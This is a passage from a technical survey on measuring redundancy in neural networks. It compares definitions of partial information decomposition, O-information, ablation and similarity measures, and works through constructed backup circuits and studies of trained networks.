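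Here i_A(t) measures how much information unit A gives about t, averaged over the activities a that occur when t is the true value. In the COPY case, observing either unit raises the probability of the true pair of results from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. I_min is therefore 1 bit, although the two units carry information about different coins. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that I_min fails to capture redundancy fully. The measure it proposes instead satisfies the *identity property*, which requires the redundancy of two units to equal their mutual information when the target is the pair itself. For two independent coins, this redundancy is zero.

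Bertschinger and colleagues start from unique information instead. Unit A has unique information if there is some decision, with some set of rewards, in which a person who sees A can do better than a person who sees B. Whether such a decision exists depends on how each unit relates to the target, but not on how the units relate to each other. They therefore consider every joint distribution Q that preserves the relation between A and T and the relation between B and T, and define

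Unq(A) = min over Q of I_Q(A:T|B),

where I_Q(A:T|B) is the information that A adds for someone who already knows B. Redundancy then follows from the equations.

This definition can produce synergy between two units that do the same job. Suppose A and B each report a coin flip and are each wrong one time in ten, so each carries 0.53 bits about the flip. If they always make the same mistakes, they have 0.53 bits of redundancy and no synergy. If their mistakes are independent, the redundancy is still 0.53 bits, but there are also 0.21 bits of synergy, because an observer can be more confident when the units agree. Either unit could replace the other equally well in both cases.

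*Shared exclusions* is the definition in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020). Seeing that A has the value a rules out every situation in which A has another value. The definition keeps only the exclusions that both units' values imply:

Red = Σ p(a,b,t) log₂ [p(t | A=a or B=b)/p(t)].

Shared exclusions can give a negative redundancy. Matthias and colleagues explain this with XOR, which here tells us whether coins A and B landed differently. Suppose both landed tails, so the answer is "no". Someone who sees A and someone who sees B both know that at least one coin landed tails. That leaves three equally likely pairs of results, only one of which gives "no". This shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true answer from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits.

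The table gives the redundancy in bits under each definition. In the last row, the target is whether an image shows a cat, a dog or a bird, with each animal equally likely. Unit A is active only for cats and unit B only for dogs.

| Units and target | Minimum mutual information | I_min | Bertschinger and colleagues | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.585 |
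| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.123 |
| COPY | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Cat detector and dog detector | 0.918 | 0.585 | 0.252 | 0.390 |

The definitions of redundancy agree only when the units are identical. A cat detector and a dog detector each carry 0.918 bits about the label, and between 27% and 100% of this counts as redundant, depending on the definition. Yet the cat detector cannot replace the dog detector, because it is inactive for both dogs and birds and so cannot distinguish them.

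AND shows that redundancy values can mislead even where the definitions agree. The first three definitions assign the two units 0.311 bits of redundancy and no unique information, although the units are independent of each other and neither can perform the other's function. This is because a person who sees only A and a person who sees only B can predict the answer equally well. Informational redundancy means that two observers would be equally informed about the target, not that the network could run on either unit alone.

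### What no definition can satisfy

Better definitions will not remove all of this disagreement. Matthias and colleagues prove that three properties of ordinary mutual information cannot all carry over to PID, even for two units:

- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the values of the target, or listing its components in another order, changes nothing.
- The chain rule holds. Redundancy about a target with two components equals the redundancy about one component, plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known.

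The proof uses two independent coin flips, A and B. The target consists of A and X, where X indicates whether exactly one coin landed heads.

When A's coin comes first, unit B carries no information about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once the result of A's coin is known, unit A adds no information about X, so the redundancy is again 0 and the total is 0. When X comes first, neither unit alone carries any information about it, so the redundancy is 0. But once X is known, each unit reveals the other's value, so A and B each fully determine the result of A's coin, which gives 1 bit of redundancy. Changing only the order of the components therefore changes the total from 0 to 1 bit.

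Every definition therefore lacks some desirable property. I_min and the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues violate the chain rule. Shared exclusions satisfies it but allows negative parts. Matthias and colleagues show that even when negative parts are allowed, a definition that satisfies the chain rule must violate one of two more basic requirements: that a unit with no information about the target shares none with other units, and that two units which each determine the target share all the information about it. Shared exclusions violates the first, as its XOR value shows.

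Another conflict arises with three or more units, where the identity property is incompatible with non-negative parts. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved this under the axioms of Williams and Beer, and Matthias and colleagues prove it from weaker assumptions. For example, suppose units A and B show independent fair coin flips, C shows their XOR, and the target is all three values. Each unit carries 1 bit, but the target contains only 2 bits, because any two values determine the third. The units therefore can't each carry a separate bit about the target, so some pair must share information. But the two units in any pair are independent and together are equivalent to the whole target, so the identity property requires them to share nothing.

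Bertschinger and colleagues' definition avoids this conflict because it covers only two sources. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) avoids it by letting the parts add up to something other than the total information. Matthias and colleagues object that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information, and that parts which don't add up to the total cannot mean what their names suggest.

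The theorems apply to definitions meant to work for every possible distribution. A definition could still have all the desired properties on a restricted class of distributions, and the proofs leave open whether one could do so for continuous variables only. But choosing a general-purpose definition means choosing which property to give up, so an experimenter should check whether a conclusion holds under more than one definition.

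### The choice of target

The same recording can give different results for different targets. Suppose units A and B again show two independent coin flips. If the target is the first coin, A has 1 bit of unique information. If the target is whether exactly one coin landed heads, the units have 1 bit of synergy. If it is whether both coins landed heads, most definitions give a mixture of redundancy and synergy. A claim that two units are redundant is therefore incomplete without a specified target.

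If the target is the correct label, PID also counts information that later layers discard. If it is the next layer's activity, PID leaves out anything that doesn't reach that layer but includes details irrelevant to the task. The network's own output is a better target for studying its behaviour, including its mistakes. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) use the label, and suggest that using the whole input instead might show how a network represents information irrelevant to its task. The target can also be the units' own future activity, as in integrated information decomposition, which researchers have applied to language models.

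Choosing a target closer to the output doesn't solve the problem of unused copies. Suppose A and B have the same activity on every input. Then I(A:T), I(B:T) and I(A,B:T) are equal for every possible target T, and all the information is redundant, whether B's outgoing weight is 1, 0 or −49. An unused copy is perfectly informative about the network's output because its activity matches that of the unit that produces the output.

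### More than two units

With three units, information can be available in more complicated ways. For example, the same information can be available either from C alone or from A and B together, but not from A or B alone. PID needs a separate part for each such pattern.

| Units | Parts | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | more than 7.8 million | 63 |
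| 8 | more than 5 × 10²² | 255 |

The number of parts for n units is the nth Dedekind number minus two, which grows very quickly with n. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) notes that a list of the parts does not determine how much information each contains. The definition of redundancy therefore has to supply far more of these amounts than it does for two units. Ehrlich and colleagues describe a full decomposition of more than five units as infeasible in practice.

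The most common shortcut is to decompose every pair of units, or a sample of pairs, and average the results. This can miss information completely. Suppose three units each record one fair coin flip, and the target is whether the number of heads is odd. No pair of units carries any information about the target, although all three together determine it. Pairwise analysis can also give a false impression of synergy. If units A and B reveal a one-bit target only when combined, but a third unit C reveals it alone, decomposing the pair A and B gives 1 bit of synergy even though the target can be recovered without combining units. Ehrlich and colleagues conclude that a sample of units gives no reliable upper or lower bound on how information is spread across the whole layer.

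Their alternative is to merge units into groups and treat each group as one source. This gives bounds on their summary measure, but with groups of d units the upper bound is d times the lower one. The bounds are therefore too loose to be very informative for the wide layers of ordinary networks.

Other measures avoid the full decomposition by calculating only the overall balance between redundancy and synergy. Simply extending co-information to three units doesn't give this balance. Williams and Beer show that interaction information is +1 bit both for pure redundancy, where all three units are copies of the target, and for pure synergy, where the target is the parity of three independent coins.

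*O-information* does separate these two cases. For n variables X₁, …, Xₙ it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(all the variables except Xᵢ)].

Positive O-information means that redundancy dominates, and negative O-information means that synergy does. Including the target among the variables gives +2 bits for the three copies and −2 bits for the parity case. With two units and a target, O-information equals the co-information. It can also be computed without a target, but then it doesn't distinguish shared noise from shared task information. Like co-information, it measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so large amounts of both can cancel. For example, three identical units together with an independent XOR triple have zero O-information.

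Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, find two averages that don't depend on how one defines redundancy. The *average degree of redundancy* is the number of single units from which an observer could obtain a piece of information, averaged over all the information:

r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ:T) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ:T).

The *average degree of vulnerability* is the average number of units that an observer cannot do without:

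v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ:T | all other units) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ:T).

Both follow from ordinary entropies, and the number of entropies required grows only in proportion to the number of units.

| Units and target | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical units | 2 | 0 |
| COPY | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| XOR | 0 | 2 |
| Three units, any two of which reveal the target | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the target t is 0, 1 or 2, r is a random number from the same range, and the three units have the values r, r + t and r + 2t, modulo 3. No single unit contains any information about t, so r̄ is zero. But any two units determine t, so removing one unit loses no information, and v̄ is also zero. With two units, redundancy and robustness to loss are the same part of the decomposition, but with three or more, information can survive the loss of any one unit even when no single unit carries it.

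Gutknecht and colleagues introduce vulnerability by imagining that one unit fails. Vulnerability is defined for an observer who knows which unit is missing and can work out the best way to read the rest. Ablation can have a different effect because the later layers of a trained network keep their old weights. For example, Casper and colleagues constructed a pair of identical units with output weights of 50 and −49. The pair has a vulnerability of zero, yet removing either unit ruins the output.

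### Continuous activity and limited data

The formulas assume that the experimenter knows the probability of every combination of activities. These probabilities are hard to determine in an ordinary network, where the same input always produces the same activity and activity can take a practically unlimited number of values. If a unit's activity differs on every training image, perhaps only in the sixth decimal place, its exact value identifies the image and therefore the label. If every unit is like this, which is possible even in an untrained network, every unit carries all the information about the label and every pair is completely redundant.

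Early studies sorted activity into bins after training. According to Ehrlich and colleagues, later work showed that the resulting numbers do not estimate the network's mutual information, and at best measure how tightly its activity clusters. Mutual information becomes meaningful if the network itself has limited precision, which researchers can impose by adding noise to the activity or restricting each unit to a few levels. Ehrlich and colleagues restrict the levels during both training and testing, so later layers receive the same rounded values that the experimenter records. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) extends one of the definitions to continuous activity, but a deterministic network still needs noise or some other limit to keep the total information finite.

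Small samples create a different error, which inflates synergy. Two units with eight levels each have 64 joint states, which makes 640 combinations to estimate with ten classes. Even if the units are unrelated to the label, a simple estimate from 10,000 images will show about 0.041 bits for the pair and 0.005 bits for each unit, because it counts chance patterns as information. At least 0.03 bits will then appear as synergy. The problem grows quickly with more units, since five of them have 32,768 joint states. Both Ehrlich and colleagues and Gutknecht and colleagues avoid it by treating the training set as the entire population, so their results are exact for those images but don't describe new ones.

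### What observational studies found in trained networks

In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) decomposed the information that pairs of neurons carry about a target and tracked how it changed during training. They found that neurons first learned redundant information and then, in a second phase, specialised, each acquiring more unique information. Ehrlich and colleagues question how much pairs can reveal early in training, because much of the information in their own networks lies in larger groups at that stage.

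To measure how large those groups are, Ehrlich and colleagues define *representational complexity*, the average number of units an observer has to see at once to obtain a piece of information:

C = Σ m(α) Π(α) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ:T),

where Π(α) is the amount of information in part α, and m(α) is the smallest number of units that gives access to it. For two units this reduces to 1 + Syn/I(A,B:T). A value of 1 means that all the information is available from single units.

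They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had three successive layers of five units, with eight activity levels per unit, and they calculated the full decomposition of each layer using shared exclusions. Across 20 training runs, average accuracy was 99.9% on the training images and 95.1% on new ones. Complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. A network that classified colour photographs into ten categories showed the same pattern after a plateau of about ten passes through the data, and its complexity ended close to 1.

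In the original networks, each of the ten output units stood for one digit, a code with a complexity of 1. When Ehrlich and colleagues instead used a binary output code with a complexity of 1.46, the complexity of the hidden layers still fell below 1.46, so the decline did not simply reflect the output format. They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels, which forced the networks to memorise. Complexity peaked after about 200 passes, as training accuracy rose. It then fell on the training images but stayed much higher on the test images.

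The complexity values depend on the definition of redundancy and on the number of activity levels. For XOR, any definition without negative parts gives a complexity of 2. Shared exclusions gives 1.42 if the units have two levels, and Ehrlich and colleagues report 1.89 for eight-level units that encode XOR in whether their activity is high or low. This dependence matters less for trends within one network, where the number of levels is fixed. They also tried two other measures on the digit networks, one based on entropies and one on the geometry of the activity. Both also fell for at least part of training, but neither declined consistently from layer to layer.

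Low complexity is not evidence of backups, because redundant and unique information both count as available from one unit. Ten specialised detectors and ten identical units could both score 1, but the average degree of redundancy distinguishes them. Gutknecht and colleagues calculated this average for a digit network of similar design and found that it rose sharply during the first pass through the data. It then kept rising in the last of the three five-unit layers but changed little in the other two. Vulnerability fell over training and was lower in later layers.

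That rise seems to conflict with the specialisation that Tax and colleagues saw late in training, but the difference may come from the networks or the method. Their earlier study examined pairs of neurons in generative networks, whereas Gutknecht and colleagues analysed whole layers of a classifier.

Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that redundancy depends on how much spare capacity a layer has. They tested networks that compress face images through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct them. With 128 units in the middle layer, vulnerability was zero in every layer, up to numerical error. Between 12 and 20 units, narrower middle layers had lower redundancy and higher vulnerability. They conjecture that networks may favour redundant codes because these tolerate small changes in the input. Spare capacity could produce the same pattern without any such benefit, since a wide layer has room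 to repeat information whether or not later layers use the repetitions.

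## Constructed circuits on which the measures disagree

Circuits small enough to work out by hand show where ablation, similarity and PID disagree. Mueller recommends starting with toy models of this kind, with the redundancy built in, to develop methods that find redundant causes.

The four circuits below differ only in their last step. In each, a message M is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two units, u₁ and u₂, both equal M on every input. The output should also equal M. Removing a unit sets its activity to 0, which is also its average, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same operation. sign(x) is +1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. When x is 0, the circuit outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability.

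- Circuit A has a parallel backup. It outputs sign(u₁ + u₂).
- Circuit B has an unused copy. It outputs sign(u₁).
- Circuit C has a dormant backup. It outputs sign(u₁) unless u₁ is 0, in which case it outputs sign(u₂).
- Circuit D has opposed weights. It outputs sign(3u₁ − 2u₂).

| | A: parallel backup | B: unused copy | C: dormant backup | D: opposed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of u₁ and u₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
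| Redundant information (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unique information and synergy (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, intact (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy without u₁ | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Accuracy without u₂ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy without both | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Interaction effect (points) | +50 | 0 | +50 | −50 |
| Accuracy with u₂ set to −M | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
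| Accuracy with u₁ set to −M | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Similarity and PID give the four circuits identical scores. The units always equal the message, and the definitions of redundancy agree in that case. Using the output as the target does not change the scores, because the output equals M on every input.

Ablation gives three different interaction effects. In A and C, either unit is sufficient on its own, so accuracy falls only when both are removed. In B, removing u₁ leaves only the coin flip. In D, the intact sum is 3M − 2M = M, which is correct, but without u₁ the sum is −2M, which is always wrong. Removing u₂ as well raises accuracy from 0 to 50%, even though u₂ carries the full bit about the message.

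Nearly all of this comes from removing u₁. Removing u₂ never lowers accuracy in any of the circuits, and removing both units always reduces it to chance. The other two tests are still useful because an experimenter doesn't know in advance which unit to remove first, and in a larger network, removing both would show whether some other unit could maintain accuracy.

A and C give the same accuracy under every removal, but they differ when the experimenter sets u₂ to −M. In A, u₂ is part of the sum on every input, so the reversed unit cancels u₁ and accuracy drops to 50%. In C, the output doesn't change as long as u₁ is active. This supports Mueller's advice to inject activity into units as well as remove it. Mueller also writes that in cases of preemption, ordinary ablation finds the active cause and misses only the backup. That is true when the backup works less well than the original, but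 the backup in C is perfect, so single ablation misses both units.

### How the replacement and the scale change the result

The interaction effects above apply to units that fail by going silent. Resample ablation, which gives a unit its value from another random input, makes all four of them zero:

| Damage under resample ablation (points) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ alone | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
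| u₂ alone | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Interaction effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under resampling, C looks exactly like B. Its backup activates only when u₁ is 0, and a resampled u₁ is always +1 or −1, so the output matches u₁ even when u₁ is wrong. Which kind of ablation can reveal a dormant backup depends on what triggers it. A backup triggered by a zero needs zero ablation, while one triggered by a conflict between u₁ and a third unit might need u₁ to be set to a wrong value.

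Whether the units interact also depends on the scale used to measure damage. Suppose the experimenter records the number before the circuit takes its sign, and multiplies it by M so that a positive score means a correct answer. In A, this score falls from 2 to 1 when either unit is removed and to 0 when both are, so the damages are 1, 1 and 2 and there is no interaction. In D, the damages are 3 and −2 for the single units and 1 for both, again with no interaction. Only C has an interaction, because its score stays at 1 until both units are removed.

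### Why recordings cannot separate the circuits

In a recording of any of these four circuits, M, u₁, u₂ and the output are all +1 half the time and all −1 the other half. An observational measure depends only on the recorded distribution, so it must give the same value for all four circuits. This applies to correlation, probe accuracy, mutual information, every version of PID, and any other observational measure.

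Collecting more data doesn't help, because new rows only repeat the same two. Suppose an analyst has to predict from recordings the output when M is +1 and u₁ is missing. The correct answer is +1 for A and −1 for D. Because the two circuits produce identical recordings, the analyst must give the same answer for both, or guess with the same odds, and will be wrong at least half the time on at least one of them.

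Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. For any method that learns from observation alone, the worst-case expected error in predicting interventions is at least half the rate at which the two most different candidates disagree. This lower bound depends only on which combinations of values occur in the data, so it does not shrink as more data is recorded.

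Their proof treats each step of a computation as a table with one cell for every combination of its inputs. Recordings fill in only the cells for combinations that occur. In the circuits here, u₁ and u₂ can each be −1, 0 or +1, so the last step has nine cells, and the recordings fill two of them. Each of the other seven could hold +1, −1 or a coin flip, so 3⁷ = 2,187 possible circuits fit the recordings perfectly. A, B, C and D are four of them. B (the unused copy) and C (the dormant backup) differ only in the two cells where u₁ is 0 and u₂ is not.

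Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with nodes in the brain. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, consider two nodes that send the same information to a third. A regression assigns each sender a weight of one half, although the receiver may use only one of them or weight them unequally. Under such a regression, all four circuits would look like A. The problem gets worse if some nodes are not recorded. Venkatesh and colleagues construct a system whose output depends on an unrecorded node, while the recorded nodes carry the same information. The recorded activity then seems to account for the output completely, but cutting the unrecorded node's connection could change the output.

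A stronger limit applies when the target is the correct label. In a feedforward network, changing the weights after a layer cannot change the layer's activity or the label, so a measure computed from those two alone cannot reflect anything that happens downstream, on any set of inputs. Only measures that include the output or some later activity could detect whether the network uses a unit.

### What breaks the tie

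Weights are the most direct evidence, because anyone who knows how the last step works can calculate the whole table without running an ablation. But this requires knowing the entire path to the output, since a unit with a large outgoing weight may feed a layer that discards its signal. Knowing the network's sensitivity to small changes is not enough, because it is the same in B and C.

Inputs on which the units differ can also help distinguish A from the other circuits. Suppose each unit copies M wrongly on one input in ten, independently of the other, so that they disagree on 18% of inputs. When they disagree, the output of B, C and D always matches u₁, while the output of A is a coin flip. All four circuits are still right 90% of the time, so accuracy doesn't show the difference. PID can detect it, but only with the output as the target. Each unit then carries 0.56 bits about the output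 in A, while in the others u₁ carries 1 bit and u₂ carries 0.32. With M as the target, each unit carries 0.53 bits about M in all four circuits.

B, C and D remain tied because neither unit is ever silent. An input that silenced u₁ but not u₂ would separate them, because C would be right, B would be at chance and D would be wrong. But whatever silenced u₁ might also alter other parts of the network, so such an input would give weaker evidence than deliberately removing u₁. Ordinary variation in the data can show how a network weighs the units it is using, but it gives little evidence about a backup that is used only when another unit fails.

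Interventions can distinguish the candidate circuits if the experimenter chooses ones for which the candidates predict different results. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose repeating this, discarding the candidates that each result contradicts, until no allowed intervention separates those that remain. Their method needs at most two experiments for the four circuits. Removing u₁ identifies the circuit if it is B or D. If accuracy stays at 100%, the circuit is A or C, and setting u₂ to −M shows which.

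The guarantee depends on the true circuit being among the candidates. If all 2,187 circuits were possible, those two experiments would fill only four of the seven empty cells, and 27 circuits would remain possible. Khanzadeh and colleagues measured what can go wrong in trained networks, using images of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink was related to the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' outputs differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, exactly as often as colour-based labels did.

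Their method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to. But some networks bypassed a unit that every candidate explanation relied on, and the method could then certify a wrong explanation with no sign of error. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates. An undiscovered backup could cause the same kind of error, because it also bypasses a unit that the experimenter believes to be essential.

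### A family of weights with identical activity

Three of the four circuits belong to a family that Casper and colleagues construct by what they call weight balancing. Each member is a pair of copies with output weights ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b). Changing b doesn't affect the intact output or either copy's activity. With θ = 1, b = 0 gives circuit A (with both weights halved, which doesn't change the sign), b = 1 gives B, and b = 5 gives D.

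| b | Weights of the two copies | Accuracy without the first copy (%) | Interaction effect (points) | Output variance from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 100 | +50 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 100 | +50 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.02 | 1.01 and −0.01 | 0 | −50 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3 and −2 | 0 | −50 | 13 |

Changing each weight by 0.02 turns a perfect backup into a unit that is always wrong on its own. This jump is an artefact of measuring accuracy in a circuit with no other inputs, where a signal of 0.01 gives the same accuracy as a signal of 1. In a real network, other signals would probably outweigh such a small one. The score, unlike accuracy, changes smoothly with b, since removing the first copy lowers it by ½(1 + b) and removing the second lowers it by ½(1 − b). A large interaction in accuracy can therefore come from a contribution too weak to be useful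 as a backup in practice.

Casper and colleagues apply their constructions to each layer, from last to first, which gives a network twice as wide with the same output. Depending on the construction, the added units are removable, linearly dependent on others, or both.

Casper and colleagues describe a procedure that can remove a linearly dependent unit even when the network needs it, by deleting the unit and recalculating the outgoing weights of those that remain. In D, changing the weight of u₂ from −2 to 1 restores the output after u₁ is deleted. The network still contains the information needed for this repair, but does not make the repair by itself. Linear dependence is enough for compression, but removing dependent units can reduce robustness. Merging the two copies in A, for example, leaves the output unchanged but removes the backup.

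Width alone also doesn't show that a network has spare units. Casper and colleagues imagine data in which the first number of each input always equals the parity of the remaining N numbers, and the label equals both. One hidden unit that reads the first number is enough to predict the label. A network could instead use 2ᴺ hidden units, each detecting one pattern of the other numbers, and every unit would be necessary.

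Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use two similar constructions to change a network's activity without changing its output. They add neurons with arbitrary inputs and zero outgoing weights, or duplicate neurons and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, as in A. In one digit classifier, they altered the hidden activity for 1,024 images until it formed a picture of two elephants, while every predicted class on the training set stayed the same. Low similarity between two networks therefore doesn't prove that they compute different functions.

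Adding noise can reveal some differences that recordings don't show. If independent noise with a variance of 1 disturbs each copy in the weight family, it adds the sum of the squared weights, (1 + b²)/2, to the variance of the output. These values, listed in the last column of the table, range from 0.5 for A to 13 for D, because the noise partly averages out in A and is amplified by the large weights in D. Small disturbances of this kind would not reveal the dormant backup in C, because they leave u₁ active, so the result would be 1, the same as for B.

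Braun and colleagues tested the effect of noise in the weights of digit classifiers with 1,024 hidden neurons. As noise increased, test error rose faster in networks with added or duplicated neurons than in the original networks. The networks with duplicates were more robust than those with added neurons, which the researchers attribute to averaging. Added neurons increase error because noise makes their zero weights nonzero, so their arbitrary activity affects the output.

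Circuits like D may be uncommon in trained networks. Many training methods penalise large weights, and the sum of squared weights across identical copies is smallest when they contribute equally to the output. Braun and colleagues argue that a preference for small weights, or for robustness to noise in them, could explain why different networks often develop similar representations. This makes A more plausible than D for a pair of identical units in a trained network, but it doesn't establish whether a particular pair is like A or D. Because the penalty applies only to weights, it gives no reason to expect or rule out a dormant backup.

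### Information without effect, effect without information

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, ask whether a measure of information can predict what happens when someone edits a network. They want to remove a bias, such as a dependence on a person's sex, by finding the units that carry information about it. Their measure of a unit's information about a message M is

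F(unit) = max over S of I(M : unit | S),

where S can be any set of other units in the same layer, including the empty set. The maximum makes the measure sensitive to synergy, so it gives each unit of an XOR pair 1 bit.

Venkatesh and colleagues give two cases where this measure does not match the effect of removing a unit. One is a unit that carries a great deal of information about the message but whose outgoing weights are all zero, like u₂ in circuit B. F is 1 bit for both units in all four circuits, so it cannot identify a unit that does nothing.

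To compare individual connections, they multiply F by the absolute value of the connection's weight. This identifies the unused copy, whose connection gets a value of zero. But D's connections get values of 3 and 2, and so do those of a circuit that outputs sign(3u₁ + 2u₂), which has a working parallel backup. Because the weighted measure ignores the weight's sign, it cannot distinguish a unit that would keep the output right from one that would make it wrong.

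Unused information can also be spread across several units. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k and k, with output weights of 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read i + j and k perfectly from the first and third units, although neither affects the answer. Together they contain all the information needed to replace the second unit, but if that unit failed, they would still contribute nothing to the output.

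Unused copies can also mislead an experimenter who does intervene. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a language model with two copies of the same grammatical information, only one of which affects its predictions. If a probe relies on the unused copy, editing the activity until the probe's reading changes alters only that copy. The predictions stay the same, and the grammar appears irrelevant to them. The equivalent mistake in circuit B would be to edit u₂ and conclude that the output does not depend on M. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise reports that changing features used only by a probe altered the probe's reading but not the language model's behaviour.

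The other counterexample from Venkatesh and colleagues is a gate, a unit that affects the output but carries no information about the message M. One unit carries M, which here is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The gate carries W, which is independent of M and is 0 or −2 with equal probability. A unit in the next layer adds the two and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When W is 0 the output equals M, and when W is −2 the output is 0 whatever M is.

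F is zero for the gate because W carries no information about M, even given the other unit's activity. But removing the gate fixes W at 0, so the message always gets through and the output's information about M rises from 0.311 bits to 1 bit. Fixing W at −2 instead lowers that information to zero.

The PID result for the gate depends on the target. With M as the target, all the information is unique to the message unit and the gate contributes nothing. With the output as the target, the circuit is an AND gate, because the output is 1 only if M is 1 and W is 0. Under most definitions, there is then some redundancy between the gate and the message unit, although neither could replace the other.

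Intervening on the gate would show that it matters, but not what it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* makes this point about image networks, where replacing activity shows which parts influence a prediction, but not whether they carry reliable information about the task or only pass on intermediate signals. Showing that W controls the message without containing it would require both the replacement experiments and the recordings.

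These counterexamples show that more information does not always mean a larger effect, but the two could still be correlated in the networks that training usually produces. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In their smallest trained networks, removing connections with larger weighted values of F tended to change the output more.

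## Trained networks: similarity compared with the effects of units

The designer of a constructed circuit can choose any outgoing weights, but training may favour some arrangements over others. Similarity might therefore help identify which units a trained network can lose, even though the constructed circuits show that it isn't a reliable guide in general.

### Similarity scores and what they leave out

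The *covariance* of two units is the average product of their deviations from their own means. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation. Doubling a unit's activity doubles its covariance with other units but leaves its correlation with them unchanged. Both measures compare only two units at a time.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) analyzes a whole layer at once. It finds the weighted sum of the units' activities that varies most across inputs, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If 30 of these components account for 95% of the variance in a layer of 100 units, a researcher can count 70 units as redundant, but PCA doesn't identify which 70. For example, when one unit's activity equals the sum of two others', any two of the three determine the third, and PCA gives no reason to call a particular one redundant.

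*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two groups of units, such as two layers, which may differ in size. Let the matrix X have a row for each input and a column for each unit in the first group, and let Y do the same for the second. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and for two single units it equals their squared correlation. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) notes that rescaling or rotating a whole group leaves it unchanged. A rotation replaces the units with mixtures of them while keeping all the distances between activity patterns, so two layers can have a CKA of 1 even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other.

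PCA and CKA both give the most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 1. The first principal component explains 99% of the variance, and the CKA between the whole layer and its first unit alone is 0.99995. The second unit looks dispensable on both measures, but neither includes the outgoing weights, and the output may depend entirely on that unit.

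### Width, prunability and linear redundancy

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size and measured their prunability and linear redundancy. For prunability, they ablated random selections of units and checked how many test images kept their predicted label. They estimated how many units they could remove while changing at most 20% of the labels, and kept the best of three random selections. For linear redundancy, they ran PCA on each layer, found how many components were needed to leave at most 5% of the variance unexplained, and subtracted that number from the number of units. The trends were similar at looser tolerances, up to 50% of labels changed and 15% of variance unexplained.

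In convolutional networks, prunability treats each position in a filter's output as a separate unit, whereas linear redundancy treats the whole filter as one unit and the positions as extra examples. The two scores can therefore be compared by trend but not by raw count.

Casper and colleagues summarise each trend as a *gain*, the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the network's width doubles. They show that the expected gain in an untrained network is 2. After training, the gain exceeded 2 in all cases except linear redundancy in Inception-v3 networks and prunability in ResNet56 networks trained on randomly assigned labels.

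A prunability gain above 2 means that the share of units a network can lose grows with width. Idle units alone cannot explain this. Suppose a network has 10 working units, and widening it adds 90 idle ones. Removing a random 20% of the units removes about two working ones both before and after widening, so the share the network can lose stays the same. Wider networks may instead spread each job over many units with small individual effects, or the winning label may have a bigger lead over the others. Spreading the work would be a form of parallel backup, but random removal doesn't show which units compensate for the loss of which others.

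The two scores can also grow at different rates. In ResNet18 networks, prunability grew much faster than width, while linear redundancy grew at about the same rate as width. Casper and colleagues conclude that the measurements respond to distinct sets of units. They may be right, but both scores are totals for a layer or network, so they don't show whether the predictable units were also the removable ones.

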